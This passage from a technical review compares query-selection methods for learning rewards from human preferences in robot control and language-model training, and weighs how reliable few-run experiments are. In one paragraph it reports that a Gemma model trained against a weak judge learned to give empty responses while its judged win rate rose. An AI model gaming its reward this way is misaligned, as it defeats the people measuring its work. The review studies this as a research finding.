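On the robot arm, the dynamics training doesn't seem to have caused the improvement. REED requires a reward network that encodes states and actions separately, and the team tested this layout without the dynamics training. With 2,500 labels on Button Press, PEBBLE scored 0.37, the layout alone 0.58, and the layout with contrastive REED 0.49. On Sweep Into, the scores were 0.15, 0.33 and 0.21. The team concludes that the layout makes no meaningful difference, which is true for the walking robots but not for these arm tasks. The distillation version collapsed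 on both arm tasks, which Metcalf and colleagues attribute to how similar the arm's observations are to one another.

Every system in these comparisons used disagreement sampling, so the gains don't measure the value of query selection, though they may come partly from better queries. REED's dynamics training changes the reward models before they score the candidate pairs, so the same rule selects different queries in REED than in PEBBLE. Without versions of both that sample queries uniformly, we can't tell how much of REED's gain depends on its queries.

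### Later work on learning from unlabelled behaviour

Verma and Metcalf tested a different way to build dynamics into the reward model, and it also improved on PEBBLE. Their own method, Hindsight PRIOR, did better than both. It trains a separate network to predict what happens next in a clip and records how much attention the network assigns to each step. The reward model learns to divide the clip's total reward in roughly the same proportions. If a step gets 30% of the attention, its target is 30% of the clip's predicted total.

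This raised the average normalized success rate on six arm tasks from 0.56 to 0.66, and the average normalized return on three control tasks from 0.48 to 0.59, with five runs per task. Dividing the reward equally among the steps did about as well as PEBBLE, so the gain seems to come from knowing which steps matter. Metcalf is an author of both papers, so this isn't an independent check on REED.

Recordings of poor behaviour can also help. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a pretraining stage that uses them. This raised PEBBLE's final return from 174 to 490 with 100 labels on Walker, and from 226 to 534 with 48 labels on a task where the agent must swing a pole upright. Both differences were statistically significant.

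Other researchers get extra information from outside the agent's experience. In *Preference VLM* (2025), a vision-language model (a network that relates images to text) supplies some of the preferences. The system matched or beat PEBBLE on five arm tasks with half as many human labels. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) has teachers explain some of their choices in words. With reasons for a quarter of the pairs, the reward model correctly predicted 78.3% of preferences on a picking task unlike its training data, compared with 54.0% for a model without reasons. Giving reasons adds to the teacher's work, so a count of labels alone would overstate the saving.

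### Uncertainty as a reason to explore

An ensemble's disagreement can also guide what the agent does. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced RUNE, which pays the agent a bonus for actions whose reward is uncertain. The agent trains on

$$r_t = \bar r(s_t,a_t) + \beta_t\,\mathrm{sd}(s_t,a_t), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0(1-\rho)^t,$$

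where $\bar r$ is the average of three reward models' outputs and $\mathrm{sd}$ is their standard deviation. The weight $\beta_t$ starts at 0.05 and shrinks over time at a rate set by $\rho$. If the models rate an action at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the agent initially receives 0.5 plus a bonus of about 0.012. If all three rate it at 0.5, there is no bonus.

Unlike disagreement sampling, RUNE sends the agent towards behaviour that the labels cover poorly. That behaviour then enters the replay buffer and can be used in queries. The two methods also measure uncertainty slightly differently. RUNE uses disagreement about the reward for one action, while disagreement sampling uses disagreement about which of two clips is better. Reward models that differ by a constant would predict the same answer to every query but still produce a bonus. Liang and colleagues limit rewards to between −1 and 1 to reduce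 this ambiguity.

They added RUNE to PEBBLE and tested it on six arm tasks, with five runs per condition. The table gives the final success rates.

| Task | Full budget | PEBBLE, full | PEBBLE, half | RUNE, full | RUNE, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 10,000 | 98% | 94% | 100% | 99% |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Door Unlock | 5,000 | 66% | 64% | 80% | 80% |
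| Door Open | 4,000 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Door Close | 1,000 | 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Window Close | 1,000 | 94% | 86% | 100% | 99% |
| Average | | 90% | 82% | 97% | 95% |

RUNE did at least as well as PEBBLE on every task with half as many labels. PEBBLE already used disagreement sampling, so this improvement is in addition to any gain from query selection. Three other exploration bonuses, none of which used the reward models, also made PEBBLE learn faster, though RUNE beat all three. So part of RUNE's benefit probably comes from exploring more, regardless of how the bonus is calculated.

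The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. On Door Close with half the labels, PEBBLE averaged 80% with a standard deviation of 40 points, which one complete failure in five runs would produce. The team also tried three values of $\rho$ and reported the best result, an advantage that plain PEBBLE didn't have.

Later tests mostly found no gain from RUNE. Metcalf and colleagues ran it ten times at each of two budgets on five tasks, and it averaged 0.46, the same as PEBBLE. It did much better on Quadruped with 500 labels (1.10 against 0.56) but worse on Cheetah and Button Press. On Sweep Into with 10,000 labels, where RUNE had originally raised the success rate by 20 points, the normalized scores were 0.29 and 0.28. Verma and Metcalf found RUNE slightly behind PEBBLE on the arm and level with it on the control tasks. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement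 Learning*, the two systems' returns on Walker and the pole task were well within each other's margins of error. The original gain may have depended on tuning $\rho$ for each task, or on a few lucky runs.

### Which gains are comparable

Metcalf and colleagues' experiments compare several methods fairly because they use the same tasks, budgets and baseline. Across the ten combinations of task and budget, contrastive REED averaged 0.64, Meta-Reward-Net 0.57, SURF 0.55, and RUNE and PEBBLE 0.46 each. The experiments did not include uniform sampling, so they can't show how the benefit of query selection compares with the benefits of these methods.

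On Quadruped, REED raised PEBBLE's score from 0.86 to 1.1 with 1,000 labels and from 0.94 to 1.3 with 2,000. The closest comparison for query selection is Lee and colleagues' work on the same task, which used the same code. They compared disagreement with uniform sampling at the same two budgets, but published the results only as charts.

UBP2 comes closer to directly testing the two uses of uncertainty. Its exploration bonuses and its query rule each added about 7 points to average success, but the query rule's 7 points may not be a gain over uniform sampling.

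Comparing scores across papers is even riskier, because the baseline's score also varies. With 100 labels on Walker, PEBBLE's return was 389 in Hu and colleagues' experiments but 174 in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. That gap is larger than many of the gains reported for new methods.

The percentages of labels saved can't be compared directly because they are measured against different baselines. Pace and colleagues' selection rule saved 34% to 42% of the labels on three tasks compared with uniform sampling from a fixed dataset. REED saved at least 75% on Walker and Quadruped compared with an agent that learns by trial and error and already selects its queries by disagreement.

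## The same question in language models

Developers train language models from comparisons much as they train walking robots. A query is a prompt with two responses, and the teacher says which response is better. Each segment is a whole response, so the reward model gives it a single number instead of adding up rewards over time steps. The Bradley-Terry formula, the ensembles and the selection rules all still apply. The results are mixed here too, partly for reasons that don't apply to robots.

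### What changes when the segments are text

A robot's reward model starts from random weights, but a reward model for text usually starts as a copy of a language model pretrained to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Developers replace its last layer with one that outputs a reward, then train the model on the labels. Pretraining greatly reduces the number of labels needed, but collecting them can still take a lot of work. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, estimate that 100,000 comparisons of summaries, at five minutes each, would take one person more than four years of full-time work.

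The pool of possible queries is also far larger. A robot has to learn to walk before a teacher can judge its walking, but a pretrained model can respond to any prompt from the start, as many times as the developer likes. Sampling 16 responses to each of 200,000 prompts gives 24 million possible pairs. A selection rule can choose which prompts to ask about, which two responses to compare, or both.

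People's judgements of text are also less consistent than a scripted teacher's judgements of a robot's speed. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual agreement between labellers at 60% to 75%. Much of the uncertainty is therefore aleatoric, which should be a problem for entropy sampling.

### Training without a separate reward model

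Once the labels are in, there are two main ways to train the language model. With reinforcement learning, the model $\pi$ maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the learned reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the language model before this stage of training. The second term is a penalty that grows as the two models' probabilities move apart. It keeps the language model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

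Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. The policy that maximizes the expression above gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving this for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a query share a prompt, so that term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. Any language model therefore has an implicit reward,

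$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

and DPO adjusts the language model until its implicit rewards predict the labels. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is $-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has made the preferred response 20 times as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely. The implicit rewards are 0.30 and −0.07, so the model predicts the teacher's choice with a probability of 0.59.

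DPO changes what makes a good query. A separate reward model can learn from a label and then score any number of new responses. DPO instead trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs, so a pair can be very informative about the teacher's preferences and still be a poor training example.

### Reward models with the same starting point

Gleave and Irving ran the first test of actively chosen comparisons on a reward model fine-tuned from a language model. They used the TL;DR dataset, in which people had compared automatic summaries of Reddit posts. Their ensemble consisted of copies of the same 417-million-parameter language model, each with a new, random last layer. They trained all the weights of each copy on its own random half of the labels, with each label counted double.

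For each query, the system drew 16 pairs at random and kept the one with the highest score, collecting up to 4,096 labels in total. Gleave and Irving tried entropy sampling, disagreement sampling and a form of Thompson sampling that picks one ensemble member at random and takes the candidate it rates highest. Over five runs, none of these produced a significantly more accurate model than uniform sampling did, on either new Reddit posts or news articles. There was little accuracy to gain, though. The same language model trained on all 92,858 labelled pairs agreed with the labellers only 61.8% of the time, and guessing would score 50%.

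A second experiment checked the uncertainty estimates directly. Gleave and Irving trained a model on the full dataset and used it as the teacher, so they knew the exact probability of every answer. They then measured whether the ensemble disagreed most on the pairs where its predictions were furthest from those probabilities. Disagreement was a poor guide to error, with a rank correlation of 0.25 for 3 members and 0.36 for 42. Even the higher correlation explains only about 13% of the variation in error. The averaged predictions were well calibrated, however, meaning that the ensemble was right about as often as its confidence implied.

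Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too alike. All of them started with the same pretrained weights below the last layer, and fine-tuning on a few thousand labels changes those weights only slightly. If the pretrained model represents a true summary and a false one in nearly the same way, no member will distinguish them well, and the members' agreement will be mistaken for certainty. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) supports this explanation. Its reward models agreed with one another substantially more when their language models came from the same pretraining run than when they came from different runs. When two reward models from different runs each picked the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time.

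Neither experiment tested whether an ensemble of separately pretrained models would choose better queries, and pretraining several models would take a lot of compute. Choosing a better starting model may help and take less compute. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several kinds of uncertainty-aware reward model, and suggests that most earlier work would have benefited from starting with a model already tuned for reward modelling.

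### Adding variety to the prompts

Melo and colleagues blamed repetition as well as poor uncertainty estimates. They used the same Reddit data, which has only about 14,000 different posts, so each post appears in six or seven pairs on average. When their system chose batches of 320 queries by information gain, only about 70% of the posts in a batch were distinct, and some appeared more than ten times in the first batch. Repetition is a less convincing explanation for Gleave and Irving's result, because drawing 16 random candidates for every query spreads the queries over many posts.

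Their method, BAL-PM, adds a second term to the score:

$$\text{information gain} + \beta\left[\log D(x) - \tfrac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)\right].$$

Here $\beta$ is a weight, set to 0.01, and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO. $D(x)$ is the distance from the prompt to its 13th nearest neighbour in the language model's internal representation, so unusual prompts score higher. $n(x)$ is the number of prompts within that neighbourhood that the system has already chosen, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. With $d = 1$, as in the experiments, the first chosen neighbour lowers the bracket by 1, the second by a further 1/2 and the third by 1/3. The system fills a batch one query at a time and updates only these counts, so it doesn't have to retrain between choices.

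BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than uniform sampling to predict preferences equally well on new Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles, which it hadn't trained on. Each result comes from five runs. Choosing queries by information gain alone was no better than uniform sampling on Reddit, though it helped on the news articles. With base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, BAL-PM still needed 31% to 33% fewer labels on Reddit, while information gain alone didn't reduce the number needed.

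Removing either the variety term or the uncertainty term from BAL-PM made the preference model worse. Entropy sampling also did much worse than information gain, as one would expect when the labellers disagree so often. The members of BAL-PM's ensemble are small networks on top of a single frozen language model, so they share even more than Gleave and Irving's did, but the ensemble's uncertainty was evidently still useful.

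This is a gain in the reward model, measured by the likelihood it gives to people's choices. Melo and colleagues didn't use the reward model to train a language model. They show that likelihood and final performance rise together in a toy problem whose prompts and responses are single numbers, which is weak evidence that they would in practice. The reward-model experiment also used a validation set of 33,083 labelled pairs to decide when to stop training. Every method used this set, so the comparison is fair. But the set has more labels than the roughly 24,000 that BAL-PM selected, and a team trying to save labels wouldn't have it.

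### A rule for direct preference optimization

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, designed a rule specifically for DPO. It first keeps the prompts for which the language model's responses are least predictable, as measured by

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \pi(y^n \mid x)$$

over $N$ sampled responses. Among these, it picks the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. On language models of about a billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the teacher, the method raised the win rate by 1% to 6% on average.

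The second step does nearly the opposite of entropy sampling and picks the pairs where the model's predicted preference is furthest from 50:50. Muldrew and colleagues wanted to find predictions that are confident but wrong, since DPO learns most from these. DPO weights each pair by the probability the model gave to the wrong answer. If the implicit rewards differ by 2, the weight is 0.88 when the model is wrong and 0.12 when it is right. If they are equal, the weight is always 0.5. A pair with a large gap therefore gets more weight on average than a tied pair only if the model is wrong on such pairs more than half the time. This is possible early in training, as Muldrew and colleagues say. But at the start $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so every implicit reward is zero and the gaps can't be used to rank pairs.

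*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this rule in online DPO, where the current language model writes the responses throughout training. The study used four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and three sets of 10,000 examples, for harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction-following. Automatic judges, ranging from a small, weak reward model to OpenAI's GPT-5 family, supplied the labels and measured how often the trained model's responses beat the starting model's. The researchers also tested each trained model on seven standard benchmarks to see whether it had lost general ability. They ran each setting three times.

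These are the results with the strongest judges. The last two columns show the change in benchmark accuracy, in percentage points.

| Data | Model | Judge | Win rate, uniform | Win rate, active | Ability, uniform | Ability, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% | −0.09 | −0.06 |
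| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% | +0.31 | −0.04 |
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.06 | +1.18 |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% | +0.33 | +0.79 |

Oh and colleagues describe the active rule's improvements as negligible, but it did worse in all six of these settings, by 7.6 points on average. On the instruction data, it barely improved on the starting model, though it preserved slightly more general ability in the harmlessness runs.

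With the weaker judges, some runs collapsed. One Gemma model learned to give only empty responses, while its win rate according to the judge rose above 70%. The active rule had a higher win rate than uniform sampling in ten of the 27 settings. In six of those ten, benchmark accuracy under uniform sampling had fallen by more than 9 points on average, but results varied so much between runs that one or two failed runs probably explain the drop. Outside those six settings, the active rule was ahead in only four of the remaining 21, by at most 2 points.

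Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may prevent such collapses in fragile models. On the harmlessness data, uniform sampling lost more than 9 points on average in three settings, while the active rule lost that much in none. On the instruction data, however, each method lost that much in three settings, so the evidence that active selection prevents collapses is weak.

The active rule also took 20.2 times as long per training cycle, about 181 seconds instead of 9. This slowdown is serious when the teacher is a fast program, but matters much less when the teacher is a person who needs five minutes to compare two summaries. The drop in win rate is the stronger argument against the rule. But the experiment tested neither disagreement sampling nor information gain, so it provides little evidence about choosing queries by epistemic uncertainty.

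### Uncertain pairs, good pairs and unequal pairs

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared many more rules. For each prompt, 30 language models from 12 families wrote one response each, and each rule picked two of the 30 for a judge to compare. The judge, a large language model, scored each response for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed the instructions. An ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model predicted the rewards and their uncertainty. Melikidze and colleagues then used each rule's labels both to train a new reward model and to train an 8-billion-parameter language model by DPO.

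The table shows each score's gain over the starting model. The reward-model column comes from a single benchmark, and the DPO column averages four, which cover mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness and general quality. Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference as significant if it is at least 0.02 in the reward-model column or 0.008 in the DPO column.

| Rule | Pairs it picks | Reward model | DPO |
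|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | Any two responses | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain preference | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that may each be the best | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| MaxMinLCB | A strong response and its closest rival | +0.230 | +0.016 |
| DRTS | One that may be the best, one that may be the worst | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible gap in quality | +0.339 | +0.120 |
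| MaxMin | The best and worst, after judging all 30 | +0.318 | +0.111 |
| DeltaQwen | One from a large model, one from a small model | +0.100 | +0.137 |

Choosing queries by uncertainty alone (InfoMax) gave a clearly worse language model than uniform sampling and a slightly better reward model, though that improvement fell just short of the threshold. Favoring good responses did worse than uniform sampling on both measures. The rules that did best, DRTS and DeltaUCB, look for a large gap in quality between responses. Melikidze and colleagues introduced both, and both beat uniform sampling on both measures. With 5,000 to 10,000 labels, they produced better language models than uniform sampling did with 60,000. The reduction in labels was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

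Uncertainty probably contributes little to the DPO gain. DeltaQwen had the highest DPO average without using uncertainty estimates or a judge. It assumes that a response from a 32-billion-parameter model is better than one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family. More than half of DRTS's advantage over uniform sampling comes from one of the four benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2, which measures general quality. Uncertainty may help more for reward models. DeltaUCB slightly outscored MaxMin, although MaxMin had the judge's scores for all 30 responses. DeltaQwen did far worse than uniform sampling for reward models, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety.

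Their explanation is that a large gap in quality between two responses gives a clear training signal, while the label for two similarly good responses is partly noise. This may also explain why *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) found that double Thompson sampling greatly reduced the number of queries. The labels there trained only a reward model, and the language model stayed fixed. A reward model used to pick the best of several responses needs to rank the good ones accurately, whereas a language model in training may learn more from examples of what to avoid.

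Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend almost the reverse of choosing large gaps. They estimate a range for the difference in reward between two responses, and ask only about pairs whose range includes zero. If the difference is between 1 and 5, the first response is better and the pair doesn't need a label. If it is between −0.5 and 0.7, the order is still unknown. DeltaUCB would choose the first pair, and Zhao and Jun's method would choose the second. They report that their method is more accurate than existing methods and makes better choices among several responses. Their theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and that the goal is to order every pair in the pool correctly. Under those assumptions, close pairs are the ones whose order still has to be learned, but they may still be poor examples for DPO.

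### Disagreement sampling with a hundred reward models

The strongest result for disagreement sampling on text comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), in which Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model by reinforcement learning on up to 200,000 prompts. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human teacher, with some randomness in its choices. For each prompt, the Gemma model wrote 16 responses, and the system requested a comparison of the pair on which 100 reward predictions varied most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this system matched an offline one trained on 200,000.

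This tenfold saving comes from several changes combined. The offline system collected all its labels on responses from the original language model, while the new system updated the language model and the reward model after every 64 labels. The new system also added a small positive constant to each training signal, which stopped performance from collapsing later in training. To isolate the effect of selection, Asghari and colleagues ran an online version that picked two of the 16 responses at random. They report the comparison only as learning curves, but they describe choosing uncertain pairs as giving a large gain in the trained language model, not just in the reward model. Their projected 1,000-fold saving is less certain because it extends the fitted curves to a million labels.

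All 100 predictions come from small networks on one shared language model, the arrangement that Gleave and Irving thought would leave too little disagreement. To keep the predictions different, Asghari and colleagues add a second network, whose random weights never change, to each small one. Training can cancel the resulting differences where there are labels, but they remain on unfamiliar responses.

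Some of the benefit may come from variety. Asghari and colleagues give an example in which the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. Before the reward model had trained on any labels, the least uncertain pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most uncertain was "positive" and "Neutral." At that stage, the networks' disagreement can reflect only how differently the language model represents the two responses. The rule therefore avoids pointless comparisons from the first query.

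### What could explain the split

Uniform sampling is harder to beat when the responses come from many different models. Sixteen responses from one model often include several with the same content, so a random pair may be a wasted query. Thirty responses from 12 families of models are much more varied, so random pairs already give useful comparisons. This could be one reason why choosing queries by uncertainty helped a great deal in Asghari and colleagues' experiments and hardly at all in Melikidze and colleagues' experiments.

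It may also explain why looking for large gaps worked for Melikidze and colleagues but not for Oh and colleagues. A pool with both large and tiny models contains real gaps in quality, and Melikidze and colleagues used a trained reward model to find them. Two responses from the same model are usually closer in quality. The implicit reward measures only how far training has shifted their probabilities, so it is a poor measure of quality until the model has learned from a fair number of labels.

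The two uncertainty rules also differ. Asghari and colleagues measure disagreement about which response is better, while InfoMax adds together the uncertainties about the two responses' rewards. Like RUNE's exploration bonus, this sum can be large even when the networks' rewards differ only by a constant, so that they agree on every preference. If all the responses' rewards are equally uncertain, InfoMax gives its highest score to two responses with equal predicted rewards, and it then behaves like entropy sampling.

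The training method probably matters too. In Asghari and colleagues' online system, half of the pairs used to update the language model combine the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards among the 16, and another quarter combine the second-highest and second-lowest. This lets the teacher label uncertain pairs while the language model trains mostly on pairs with unequal predicted rewards. DPO trains on the same pairs that the teacher labels, so the pairs have to suit both labeling and training. Asghari and colleagues' version without a reward model did somewhat better than offline training but wasn't competitive with their online system.

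## How far the measurements can be trusted

Most of these experiments share two weaknesses. They compared selection rules over a handful of training runs, although the same system can score very differently from one run to the next. They also used scripted teachers, which, unlike people, label clips for free and rank two almost identical clips as reliably as a fall and a sprint.

### How many runs a fair test needs

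Training runs with the same settings differ because the networks start from different random weights and the agent tries different random actions. If scores have a standard deviation of $s$ across runs, and each rule gets $n$ runs, the difference between the two rules' average scores has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$.

Suppose scores range from 0 to 100, $s$ is 20 points, and one rule is truly better by 10 points. The table shows how often an experiment would detect this gain, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero.

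| Runs per rule | Standard error of the difference | Chance of detecting the gain | Chance that the worse rule comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 points | 9% | 27% |
| 5 | 13 points | 12% | 21% |
| 10 | 9 points | 20% | 13% |
| 63 | 4 points | 80% | under 1% |

The last row comes from the usual formula for sample size,

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2 s^2}{\delta^2} \approx 63,$$

where $\delta$ is the true gain, 1.96 sets the 95% confidence level and 0.84 the 80% chance of detection. A gain of 20 points would need only 16 runs per rule, but a gain of 5 points would need about 250.

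Small experiments also exaggerate the gains they detect. With five runs per rule, the observed difference has to reach about 25 points to be statistically significant, so a significant lead for the better rule would be at least 2.5 times its true gain of 10 points.

A null result from three runs is equally weak evidence. The confidence interval extends 32 points either side of the observed difference, or about 45 if the team has to estimate $s$ from the same six runs, so two equal averages would be consistent with a large gain or a large loss. Ibarz and colleagues ran each of their Atari experiments three times. If their remark that ensemble selection brought no improvement rests on similar numbers, it can't rule out a useful gain.

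A standard deviation of 20 points is realistic for these systems. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained soft actor-critic, the learning algorithm PEBBLE uses, 100 times on each of 59 control tasks. On the DeepMind Control Suite, its scores near the end of training had an average standard deviation of 8.5 points out of 100, even though the agent had the true reward. Learning from comparisons adds variation from the labels and the reward model. When Hu and colleagues ran PEBBLE on walking robots, its standard deviations were 10 to 30 points on the same scale.

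The scores often don't follow a bell curve either. Tanaka and Mahmood found many lopsided and two-peaked distributions, and on one task about 30% of the runs of PPO, another common learner, failed completely. At that failure rate, two identical conditions with five runs each would differ by two or more failures about 30% of the time. On a robot-arm task where each run either learns the task or doesn't, that difference would be a gap of at least 40 points in the success rate.

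A reward model's accuracy probably varies less between runs than the agent's return. When Tanaka and Mahmood trained networks on ordinary labelled data, the middle 90% of runs spanned at most 5 points, compared with about 25 for soft actor-critic. But those networks had large datasets, and a reward model trained on a few dozen labels is likely to vary more.

### What few-run comparisons got wrong

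Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how misleading results from a few training runs can be. They trained five kinds of agent 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew a few runs at random to see what a typical paper would have reported. Most earlier results on this benchmark came from three or five runs. The median score across games varied so much that the published ranking of two agents, DER and OTR, may have been wrong. A reliable median needed 50 to 100 runs, well above the 20 or 30 many researchers considered enough.

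They found similar problems on the DeepMind Control Suite, where most of the methods they checked didn't consistently rank above the methods they were said to beat. Some papers had also reported the highest score an agent reached during training instead of its score at the end, and on Atari this choice changed the scores by more than the real difference between methods. LEMUR's scores, which come from the best of six policies, could be inflated in a similar way.

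Agarwal and colleagues recommend three changes that work with three to ten runs per task:

- Report a confidence interval for the overall score. A computer resamples the runs within each task, recalculates the score thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results.
- Plot the share of runs that exceed each possible score, which reveals failed runs that an average hides.
- Summarize with the interquartile mean, which needs fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement.

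They advise against treating $p < 0.05$ as a dividing line, because a non-significant result doesn't show that there is no effect. They also ask researchers to publish the score of every run. Even their intervals are too narrow with three runs, though they work well with ten.

Their approach gains most of its precision by pooling tasks. In the example above, 13 tasks with five runs each would give 65 runs per rule, enough to detect an average gain of 10 points. *B-Pref* compared selection rules on only one robot, so there was nothing to pool. Shin and colleagues had 16 tasks, and ensemble disagreement beat uniform sampling on 14. If both rules were equally good, a split at least that lopsided would occur only about 0.4% of the time, so the combined result is stronger evidence than any single one of their three-run comparisons. But on the five tasks where an informative reward mattered most,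 disagreement won four, and a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance 38% of the time.

Running enough repeats on one task often takes too much computing time. According to Agarwal and colleagues, five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor, or about four days per run. At that rate, testing two rules with 63 runs each on a single game would take about 500 days.

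### Why uncertain pairs may be hard to judge

More runs wouldn't make the scripted teacher more like a person. The script can always rank two clips of the same gait, even when a person might see no difference between them.

Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) argue in *S-EPOA* that disagreement sampling makes this worse because it favours near-ties. Their proof assumes that each reward model's estimate of a clip's total reward is correct on average, with the same amount of random error for every clip. The Bradley-Terry curve is steepest at 50:50, so a given error in reward shifts the predicted preference most when the clips are equally good. For example, if the estimated difference in total reward varies by one unit either way, the predicted preference ranges from 0.27 to 0.73 for two equal clips, but only from 0.88 to 0.98 for two clips that differ by three units.

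The argument's weak point is its assumption that reward models err equally on all clips. They probably err most on unfamiliar behaviour, so the ensemble may disagree about a pair because one clip shows something new, even though a person could immediately see which clip is better. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how often disagreement sampling picks near-ties.

*CLARIFY* used a scripted teacher that skips near-ties. On four tasks, this teacher could judge 13% to 32% of the queries that OPRL selected by disagreement, compared with 36% to 50% of the plain reward model's queries. The paper doesn't specify how the plain model selected its queries. If it selected them at random, disagreement sampling cut the average share that the teacher could judge from 43% to 21%. This is consistent with *B-Pref*, where uncertainty-based rules produced extra ties with the Equal teacher.

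### What happened with real people

People make more mistakes when the clips they compare are more similar. In both *S-EPOA* and *CLARIFY*, labels matched the true reward less often when the difference in return was smaller. The researchers labelled the clips themselves in both studies and knew the tasks well, so other people might find similar clips even harder to compare.

Letting people decline to answer prevents many of these mistakes. In a test for *DAPPER* (2025), a system designed to ask about pairs that people can tell apart, participants said they couldn't distinguish about 60% of the most similar pairs. When they did state a preference, it was correct more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity.

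*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) reports that queries chosen by ensemble disagreement "often look identical to humans". To make the questions answerable, its researchers let people skip difficult queries and sampled more queries uniformly, which meant partly giving up active selection.

*CLARIFY* reports the most detailed comparison, in which people gave 100 labels per run to train a walking robot, with three runs per method.

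| | OPRL (disagreement) | CLARIFY |
|---|---|---|
| Queries answered | 53% | 63% |
| Answers that matched the true reward | 67% | 87% |
| Agent's average return | 266 | 421 |

Out of every 100 queries, OPRL would get about 36 correct answers and 18 wrong ones, while CLARIFY would get about 55 correct and 8 wrong. The gap in return is about four times its standard error, which is large for an experiment with three runs.

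CLARIFY also uses disagreement to choose queries, so this isn't evidence against choosing them by uncertainty. It first learns a map that places two clips far apart if the teacher could tell them apart. It uses the map to discard many pairs that are likely to be ambiguous, then picks from the rest by disagreement. With a scripted teacher, a version that simply chose the pairs most likely to be clear succeeded 61% of the time instead of 78% on Dial-turn, and 49% instead of 68% on Sweep Into. The team thinks this version's queries were too similar to one another.

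In theory, easy questions are also limited in what they can reveal. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) argues that a learner has to observe decisions close to a person's point of indifference to identify their preferences exactly. Suppose someone will accept a slightly slower robot if it uses much less energy. If one robot in a comparison is both faster and more efficient, their choice doesn't show how much speed they would give up. Only pairs that make them hesitate can show that.

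Making the hard questions easier to answer may work better. Merker and colleagues did this by telling people which feature the robot was uncertain about.

There is very little direct evidence on how people respond to disagreement sampling compared with uniform sampling. In Shin and colleagues' pilot study, the two did about equally well, but people had labelled only random pairs in advance. The tests with people in *S-EPOA* and *CLARIFY* compared new methods with disagreement sampling or existing systems, not with uniform sampling, and neither paper reports how long people took to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) points out that slow, frustrating questions would be a drawback in themselves.

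### Choosing clips with visible motion

SENIOR, the robot-arm system from Ni and colleagues, tries to make queries easier by looking at how the arm moves. They argue that an ensemble may be very uncertain about a clip in which the arm hardly moves, although the clip teaches the agent little and invites a wrong label. SENIOR chooses its queries in three steps:

1. It draws random pairs of clips from the replay buffer and measures how tightly the positions of the robot's hand cluster in each clip. Loose clusters mean more movement.
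2. It keeps the 30% of pairs with the most movement.
3. It finds the main axis of movement in each clip and selects the pairs whose axes are least alike.

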